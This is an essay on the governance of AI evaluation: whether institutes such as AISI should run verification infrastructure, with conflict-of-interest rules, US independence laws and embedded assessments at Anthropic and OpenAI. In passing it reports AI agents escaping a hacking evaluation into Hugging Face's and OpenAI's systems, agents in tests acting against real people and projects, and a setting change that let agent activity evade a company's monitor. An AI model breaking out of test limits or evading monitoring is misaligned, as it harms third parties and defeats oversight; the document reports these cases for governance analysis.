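Operators do not always notice their own failures first. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a case from the same summer in which a system using OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking evaluation and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test.

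Jake Taylor helped set up the US centre in 2023 and now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI. He thinks the government's main mistake was where it placed its evaluators, who needed to work inside and alongside the leading developers but had neither the money nor the access to do so. He compares AI testing with chipmaking, where a manufacturer has to measure a wafer after each step to find out which step went wrong, because testing only the finished wafer shows just that it failed. This is a good argument for evaluators being close to the work, but they could do that without running anything, for example by having staff inside the developer's own testing team.

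### The lack of a neutral operator

If evaluators do not run the infrastructure, somebody else has to, and the obvious alternatives have problems. Developers would be checking themselves, and so would the cloud companies that develop AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers on behalf of their industry. AI companies would fund it and could volunteer models for testing up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". He seems to be objecting to who pays and who decides, since he also wants public evaluators to sit alongside developers' engineers. He proposes that the US centre publish standard tests and that federal agencies ask suppliers for their results.

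Few specialist organisations could take on the work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton (2026) estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on AI verification, across fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical research into verification for international agreements has been below £15 million. These figures are rough, and Milton has a commercial interest because he runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology. He admits to "talking our own book".

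Milton's answer, published in August 2026, is for AISI to start a verification team. He sets out five steps:

1. AISI reviews existing projects from outside, including a pilot that Amodo is building. It could also try to defeat them, for instance by disguising the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an existing one.
2. It asks AI developers which verification projects they would most like to see finished.
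3. It makes early grants to companies, non-profits and academic groups.
4. It sets up its own research team, modelled on its existing teams for attacking safeguards and for alignment, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.
5. It hosts joint experiments with companies and other governments, along the lines of the Joint Verification Experiment that the United States and the Soviet Union held on nuclear testing.

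Milton thinks that even a £10 million project would put the UK in the lead. He adds that government staff with practical experience of the technology would be better able to negotiate over it. Companies like his could benefit from the grants and from having AISI's name on a published review of their work. That does not make the plan bad, but AISI would need a way to choose projects without relying on advice from the people it might fund.

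Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, want AISI to "anchor" the UK's market for AI assurance, the business of testing and checking AI systems for others. They would start with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. If public bodies, testing firms and AI companies all adopted it as the standard, new firms would save the cost of building their own tools, and British firms could hire people who already knew the software. AISI would also help set requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic tester. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met those requirements, giving public buyers a list of suppliers.

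They cite government figures that put the industry's contribution to the economy at more than £1 billion a year now and its possible value at nearly £20 billion by 2030, assuming the government makes the right interventions. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff.

Neither proposal would have AISI permanently run a service that others relied on. Under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan, firms would run their own copies of Inspect and another body would issue the certificates. Milton's team would do research, fund it and host experiments. The shortage of neutral operators is a good reason for AISI to help build the first systems, but not for it to keep running them once another body can.

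### The access dispute of September 2026

Supporters of evaluator-run infrastructure can point to AISI's loss of access to American models as proof that access is easily lost when it depends on someone else's permission. The trouble began before the White House's request became public. In June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Over the summer it also temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models.

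At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identified the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. A senior American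 official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The dispute is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks earlier. The reversal did not oblige anyone to share a model. According to The Straits Times, it meant American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

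Owning more infrastructure would not have helped AISI much, because it already had its own test environment, software and engineers. It could not use them on Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not supply the model, but it used them that same month on Astra, which OpenAI did supply.

A secure enclave run by AISI would probably have made no difference either. Enclaves protect a developer's weights, but the White House wanted time to protect American systems before foreign partners had the models. AISI would still have learned what the models could do by testing them in an enclave.

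An evaluator's own infrastructure is more useful when nobody can withhold the model. AISI can run open-weight models on its own computers without asking permission, and it can test a commercial model through the ordinary interface once it is on sale. But these tests usually come after release, when it is harder to act on the results.

Infrastructure might also eventually give AISI some bargaining power. If British public bodies bought only AI systems that had passed tests meeting AISI's requirements, a developer that skipped the tests would lose sales. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's procurement plan could be a step toward this. But an American company would still have to weigh British contracts against a request from its own government.

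A legal power to demand access would address the problem more directly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Enforcement would be difficult because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. If the power worked, AISI would need secure places for the tests, which would make the case for running its own infrastructure much stronger.

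## The case for keeping evaluators at arm's length

The opposing view is that an evaluator should not build, run or profit from the systems it relies on or judges. Some other body would operate the enclaves, signing keys and registries, and the evaluator would report on whether they work. The argument has three steps:

1. An operator wants its system to pass inspection, because a serious fault would cost it money, users or reputation.
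2. A body that helped to build or run a control therefore cannot credibly judge it. Its staff may miss faults they would rather not find, and outsiders cannot tell an honest clean report from a dishonest one.
3. Regulators, insurers and other relying parties discount its findings, so the infrastructure fails at its main job, which is to let strangers trust a claim.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second is overstated, because operators do sometimes report their own faults, as AISI did when agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations. Such admissions are easy to believe because they are embarrassing. The doubt applies to favourable reports, which are most of what a verification service issues, such as confirmation that a test ran as agreed or that a signature is valid.

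The third step assumes that relying parties know about the conflict and allow for it, but they may not. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings anyway, until the housing market collapsed. If they had discounted the ratings, the conflict would have done less damage.

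### Money, reputation and self-review

An evaluator has a financial conflict of interest when its income depends on the party it judges. In September 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to create a full evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite the partnership in a warning about the terms on which developers admit outside assessors. They worry that an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, though they don't report that Accenture has softened a finding.

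Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the same market. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the licensing of private testers as independent verification organisations (IVOs), expects competition between them to produce a "race to the top". Which view is right probably depends on who chooses the assessor, since a developer may prefer an easy one, while an insurer that will have to pay for accidents has more use for a strict one.

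An evaluator can have a reputational conflict of interest in infrastructure it runs, even if it makes no money from it. AISI, for example, earns nothing from its Inspect software. But if someone found that Inspect had been scoring a class of tests wrongly, AISI would have to cast doubt on its own published results and those of everyone else who uses the software, so it would have a reason to hope the error was small.

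Self-review is the conflict of interest most specific to running infrastructure. After a model attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July 2026, AISI investigated the failure of its own test environment. Its engineers knew the system best, so an internal investigation was a sensible way to find the fault quickly, but a poorer way to assure outsiders that the repaired system was safe.

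The three conflicts need different remedies. Changing who pays can address the financial conflict but does little about the other two, so a government institute funded entirely by taxpayers can still review its own work. Developers' definitions of independence tend to focus on money. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a framework in which Anthropic asked that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that the individual reviewers have no major conflicts. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still assess a system it had built.

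Moving an evaluator into a separate organisation doesn't remove every influence on its work. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues also admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure political or ideological conflicts.

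### Rules in accounting and product testing

Other fields have written rules against self-review. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a public company's auditor from selling it certain other services while auditing it, including bookkeeping, management functions and "financial information systems design and implementation". An auditor that had designed the accounting system would later have to judge the figures that system produced.

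The ban covers only a firm's own audit clients, so the firm can design systems for other companies. It can also sell an audit client services that are not on the list, such as most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them beforehand. Kalkar and colleagues use the Act to argue that an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates, but they do not extend the argument to running test tools.

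Three international standards, published jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, set similar rules for organisations that check products and processes:

- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, which decide whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent. An accreditation body cannot offer "any service that affects its impartiality", such as consultancy or the kind of testing it accredits others to do.
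- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A certifier cannot be "the designer, implementer, operator or maintainer of the certified process".
- ISO/IEC 17020, in its 2012 edition, sorts inspection bodies into three types. A type A body is fully independent and takes no part in the "design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance" of what it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A type C body can belong to an organisation that makes or uses the items and can also inspect for outsiders. It has to keep the two kinds of work apart, and normally the same person cannot both make an item and inspect it.

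These rules restrict an inspector's involvement with the thing it inspects, but they allow it to own its instruments, as testing laboratories usually do. An evaluator that runs an enclave to test a developer's model would be in a similar position to a laboratory that owns its scales. It would break the rule in ISO/IEC 17065 if it also certified that enclave service as secure. By this standard, evaluators can run infrastructure as long as someone else assesses it.

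Type C bodies show that some fields accept less than full independence. AISI would resemble one if it ran a signing service and a separate AISI team assessed that service for outside users. This functional separation would keep useful knowledge within one organisation, but both teams would still answer to the same director, who would have to publish any bad news about AISI's own service.

### Whether selling other services makes audits worse

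The research on accountants is less damning than the Sarbanes-Oxley ban might suggest. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared the fees that about 3,000 American companies disclosed in 2001 with signs that managers had manipulated reported profits. Companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing made larger unexplained accounting adjustments and more often met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high fees for these services.

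Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the same question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* They found that the result for accounting adjustments depended on how researchers controlled for company performance, and they found no systematic evidence that auditors had given up their independence.

Two other studies looked at outcomes closer to the auditor's own judgement:

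- DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts whether such a company will survive is supposed to say so in its report, at the risk of losing the client. Auditors that earned more from other services were no less likely to issue this warning.
- Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial information systems had no significant link with corrections, and neither did fees for internal audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, while those that bought unspecified other services had more.

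The systems design result is the most relevant to AI evaluators because it most closely matches building a control and then auditing it. It counts against the second step of the argument. But all four studies are observational, and well-run companies may choose to buy different services from their auditors than badly run ones do. The auditors also faced lawsuits and professional discipline, which AI evaluators mostly don't face.

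The best experimental evidence is about who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

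The trial is strong evidence for cutting the financial link between an auditor and its subject. But it changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as cutting that link. It did not test self-review, since none of the auditors had built the factories' equipment. The evidence therefore better supports keeping evaluators away from developers' money than keeping them away from infrastructure.

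### Two plans for dividing the work

In July 2026, after Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, three researchers argued that the body's design mattered more than its legal form. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, want to separate three functions in both structure and funding from the start:

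- Safety specifications: These define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for them.
- Infrastructure: AI companies should pay to build and maintain shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, the consortium whose questions AVERI used in the Google pilot. Common tools would make different evaluators' results comparable.
- Evaluation: Institutions with a record of serving the public should run the tests. The authors suggest pairing RAND, which has experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and having them coordinate other evaluators.

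Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know the agencies that would have to work with such a body. They concede that no institution has yet evaluated frontier AI at scale.

The weak point of their plan is infrastructure. They keep industry money away from the specifications because it might influence what the specifications say, but whoever operates the test tools also has influence, through updates, logs and admission decisions. An operator that relied on AI companies for its budget might hesitate to log every failed run. Nguyen and colleagues would require companies to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect the operator from sudden pressure, but the companies would still be its only source of money when the agreement came up for renewal.

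Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, divide the work more finely. They set out four principles:

- "IVO evaluation findings are evidence, not verdicts." The evaluator reports what it found, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it.
- "Those who set rules do not apply them." Legislators decide which uses of AI need an evaluation, and standards bodies decide what evaluators should measure against. Neither conducts evaluations.
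- "Those who apply rules do not police themselves." A separate body designates IVOs, reviews samples of their work and can remove their status. Others certify individual evaluators and settle disputes.
- "Those who pay for evaluations do not control them." Companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator chooses and pays the evaluator.

The fund would work much like the Gujarat trial. IVOs would bid for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject bids that fell short on expertise or security before comparing prices. The company could object to the chosen IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick another. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat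 tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

The plan assigns roles to 15 kinds of participant, from insurers to arbitrators, but none of them has the job of running shared test infrastructure. The third principle suggests that an IVO could run a test platform for its own work, but that some other body would have to check the platform. Two of the paper's authors organise FRAME, a project at Virginia State University that provides shared testing infrastructure and evaluation methods, so they have a practical interest in the answer.

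The plan's main drawback is the number of new institutions it needs. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the designation body, the fund administrator and several others do not exist or have no mandate for this work. Until that changes, strict separation would leave some jobs undone.

### Independence in the new American laws

American legislators have begun to write independence rules for AI assessors. Most of the rules concern money and control by the developer.

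| Measure | Status | Independence rule | Rule on running tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; evaluation is voluntary | No operational or management dependence on the assessed party; no pay tied to results | No ban; applicants list the technologies they will use |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | No interest that would impair objectivity; no auditing one's own work | Auditors cannot audit what they operated for the client |
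| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | Auditors must be financially independent of frontier companies | None reported |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; pilot with up to five IVOs | None reported | None reported |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Independence from the AI industry | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Licence revocable for material failures of independence | None reported |
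| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Independence from the AI industry | None in the licensing conditions |

Virginia has only commissioned a study of IVOs. In Connecticut, according to Fathom, the Department of Consumer Protection will administer the pilot.

California's AB 1405 comes closest to a ban. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars a registered auditor from auditing anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". An evaluator that ran a monitoring system inside a company could not then audit that system for the same company. But it could still run the system for a company it did not audit, much as Sarbanes-Oxley lets accounting firms do other work for companies they do not audit.

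The words "for the auditee" leave a gap. An evaluator that ran a signing service for the whole industry could argue that it ran the service for the public and was therefore free to audit a company's use of it. The law also covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which excludes most of what AISI and METR do. Licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead.

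SB 813 creates the IVO designation but does not require any company to hire an IVO. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" among the criteria. This criterion could favour evaluators that run their own infrastructure. An IVO that could test a model only on the developer's cloud, as AVERI did in the Google pilot, might have trouble showing that it had no operational dependence. The state's Government Operations Agency could settle this question in the detailed criteria, which it has until January 2028 to develop.

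The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO, which would report on them at least every six months. Licence applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would also have an IVO judge remedies it had chosen, because an applicant must explain how it will prescribe corrective action and then assess whether the developer has carried it out. The IVO's licence would be at risk if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives the IVO a good reason to be strict before it approves a model, but also a reason not to look for its own mistakes afterwards.

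The earlier federal draft has a different problem. According to Rep. Obernolte's office, the draft would have the US centre license the IVOs, even though the centre also evaluates models. Kalkar and colleagues think a designation body should not conduct evaluations, and ISO/IEC 17011 has much the same rule for accreditation bodies. The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This only partly separates the two jobs, because the centre belongs to the same department.

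### Distance without access

Critics of the arm's-length approach reply that an evaluator that doesn't help run the verification infrastructure can judge only what others show it. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from a study of IVOs for a Virginia legislative commission that such an evaluator would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about today's arrangements, in which companies grant access one release at a time.

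The objection is correct about current practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The paper describes the top two levels as beyond present techniques and organisations, and recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for the industry.

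But an evaluator can get access without owning the infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs timely access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to report any important limits on what they saw. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes over access. "Insufficient evidence" would also be a valid finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* also combines deep access with safeguards for independence, such as a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

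A legal right of access may not be enough if someone else holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's state auditor asked the Unemployment Insurance Agency for data from an automated system. The agency relied on an outside contractor, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve the data and failed to supply credible and complete records in time, which hampered later audits.

An arm's-length operator of AI infrastructure could end up in the contractor's position, since it would hold the logs and attestations that an evaluator needs. The FRONTIER Act places the duty to grant access on the developer. If another company ran the enclave or the registry, the evaluator would need the same access rights against that company.

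## The case for dividing control among several bodies

A middle position is that several bodies can share the job of running verification infrastructure, whereas the arguments for and against evaluators running it both tend to assume a single operator. An evaluator could write software for others to run, hold one share of a signing key, or test a system from the inside while another body stays in charge of it.

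An insurer deciding whether to cover a company that uses a certain AI model could look the model up in a registry of signed evaluation results. It would find an entry giving the model's fingerprint, the test, the date and the result, and would check the signature. Somebody has to write the registry's software, decide which results to admit, hold the signing key, withdraw entries that turn out to be wrong, and inspect how all of this is done. There are at least four ways to divide these tasks. No full registry of this kind exists yet, so nobody can compare how well the four work in practice.

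| Design | Who can act alone | Who can block | Who answers for a failure | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator writes open software and others run it | Each operator, in its own registry | Each operator can refuse an update or an entry | Each operator, for its own registry | Developers choose the most lenient registry; one bug reaches them all |
| A separate non-profit or public body operates | The operator | The operator, by refusing entries | The operator | It runs short of money or gives in to its funders |
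| Parties that distrust each other share control | Nobody | Any group big enough to leave too few key holders | Nobody, unless the agreement names someone | Deadlock, or signing without checking |
| Two teams in one institute operate and assess | The institute's head | The institute's head | The institute | The head holds back a bad finding |

### Open software that others run

AISI already publishes its Inspect testing software for others to run. It would do the same with the registry code, and an accreditation body, a foreign institute and a private firm might each run a registry with its own key. AISI could not forge or delete entries in any of them, and someone who stole one key could sign false entries in only that registry. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) recommend open projects of this kind. They think companies may support such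 projects because a shared system would make it easier to satisfy regulators in several countries.

The main weakness of dividing control is that developers could shop around. A developer that did badly in a strict registry could get a better result listed in a lenient one, much as banks took their securities to a second rating agency. Relying parties would have to learn which registries to trust.

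AISI would also keep some power through updates, which most operators would probably install without reading the code. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability for faults, so an insurer that lost money because of AISI's mistake would have to seek compensation from the registry's operator, which might not be able to recover anything from AISI.

### A separate operator

A non-profit or public agency could instead run one registry for everyone, while evaluators submitted results and inspected the service. Those relying on the results would know whom to hold responsible, and an evaluator could not quietly remove an embarrassing result. The operator would still control admission to the registry, so it would need published rules and an outside body to hear appeals.

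Paying for the operator is harder. Charging developers fees would create the same conflict of interest as the industry-funded test tools in Nguyen and colleagues' plan. Public money would avoid this conflict but give the government providing it some influence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and a registry would face the same problem.

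### Joint control between rivals

If the parties don't trust any single operator, they can use threshold control. Five bodies might each hold a share of the signing key, with any three needed to sign an entry. One dishonest holder could not then issue a false record alone. But the key holders might all sign a false result that the software showed them, so they also need to trust the computers and the code.

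Harack and colleagues address the hardest case, in which rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The neutral data centre in Harack's later sketch comes from their report. The states would build, maintain and secure it together. They would all inspect the hardware there and in the data centres being checked, then monitor it continuously to prevent later tampering. They would also review each other's code before it ran.

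Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so a state could never be sure that a rival's chip had no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues therefore propose putting new verification functions on simpler devices outside the AI chip, for example in the network equipment. The parties could test these devices together, or make them together in factories that use older technology. Harack and colleagues think this could take as little as several months of focused work, while new features on AI chips would take years to spread. They also suggest running two verification systems side by side, one relying on the security features of existing AI chips and the other on the network devices, so that a hidden flaw in one system would not be enough to deceive everyone.

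Both sides need to read the code, but the test questions may have to stay secret, as they did in the Google pilot. The state being tested then has to worry that a secret test is a disguised way of stealing its data. The 2025 report calls for "meta-evaluations", methods of showing that a private test does what its owner claims and nothing else, but accepts that they may never be perfect.

A national institute would struggle to run a verification system for other countries. AISI and its American counterpart answer to ministers or officials who may want to use what the institutes learn. The host country's government could also seize the machines or cut their power. Harack and colleagues note that the location of crucial hardware affects how states see the risk that one of them will leave the agreement. The access dispute of September 2026 divided two close allies, and China would have much stronger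 reasons to object to a registry on American or British premises.

National institutes could still take part on behalf of their countries. Each could inspect the hardware, review the code, hold a share of the key and write its own secret tests. Harack and colleagues want states to start developing such tests now.

Harack and colleagues still list the design of the neutral data centre as a research problem. Joint control makes most sense where no party would accept another as operator. Most domestic users of a registry are not in that position, and joint control would be excessive for an insurer that wants to check a commercial model.

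### Two teams in one institute

The cheapest option is functional separation, with one team at an institute such as AISI running the registry and another assessing it. The institute would clearly be answerable for the result, and its assessors could get the logs without negotiating with another organisation. But one director would oversee both teams, so control would really be divided only if the assessors could publish without the director's permission. Even then, the arrangement would not reassure a foreign government that distrusted the whole institute.

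### Testing from inside a developer

An evaluator can also work inside a system that the developer runs. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Because the developer still operates the system, it can change the system on its own, refuse a request for access and, in a voluntary arrangement, end the visit. The evaluator is responsible only for its report. For a registry, an embedded assessor could check that the model a developer submitted was the one it was really using, which would be hard for an outside tester.

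METR carried out the first of these assessments in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR had neither built nor operated the system, which weakens the claim that evaluators must run a system to learn where it is weak.

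The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions about its data and then to give them more complete records, and METR thinks this greatly strengthened the report.

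OpenAI set the scope, however, and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. It received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day (Fortune, 2026), but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

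METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but its disclosure is still better evidence of the harm in relying on companies for access than anything in Adan and colleagues' African cases.

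### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it. Anthropic can require redactions in the team's reports but cannot veto the reports themselves.

The older terms were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text, though it removed nothing.

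Redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

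OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, on these conditions:

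- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
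- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings without redactions. Transluce can also take disputes to it.

Transluce says that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit, because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the risks of models that the public cannot test. The board committee will see those results, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

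Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule barring Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

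Goodfire is closer to a supplier. It will use its own software to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire's software became part of OpenAI's safeguards, Goodfire would no longer be a good choice to judge them.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter the people with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded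 evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Other industries also restrict their inspectors. Charnock and colleagues point out that European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems, and that international nuclear inspectors can visit only agreed points in a facility and can be appointed only with the host state's consent. But those inspectors work under laws and treaties, while AI developers are acting voluntarily.

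*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The March assessment shows that METR can find flaws a company is willing to fix, but it is weaker evidence that METR could expose something the company wanted to hide.

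Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a right to take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. These measures would make it harder for a developer to ignore its assessors. However, Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication, which would bring back the veto in another form.

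### Blame, cost and delay

When several bodies share control, each can blame the others. If an insurer relied on a false registry entry, the evaluator might blame the software, the software's author might blame the operator, and the key holders might blame the evaluator whose result they had signed. The simplest remedy is for the agreement to make one body liable to those who rely on the registry, and to let that body recover its losses from whoever was at fault. The liable body would need enough money or insurance to pay claims. Anthropic has similarly said of embedded evaluation that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, though such a statement gives an injured outsider no new right to compensation.

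Divided control also costs more. Two verification systems need two sets of equipment and people who understand each. Vetting embedded assessors and giving them secure devices and workspace takes up the time of a developer's engineers, lawyers and managers. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to bear the heavier relative burden because so few organisations can do the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. That figure includes the evaluation itself as well as the cost of involving a second organisation, so it doesn't show how much dividing control adds.

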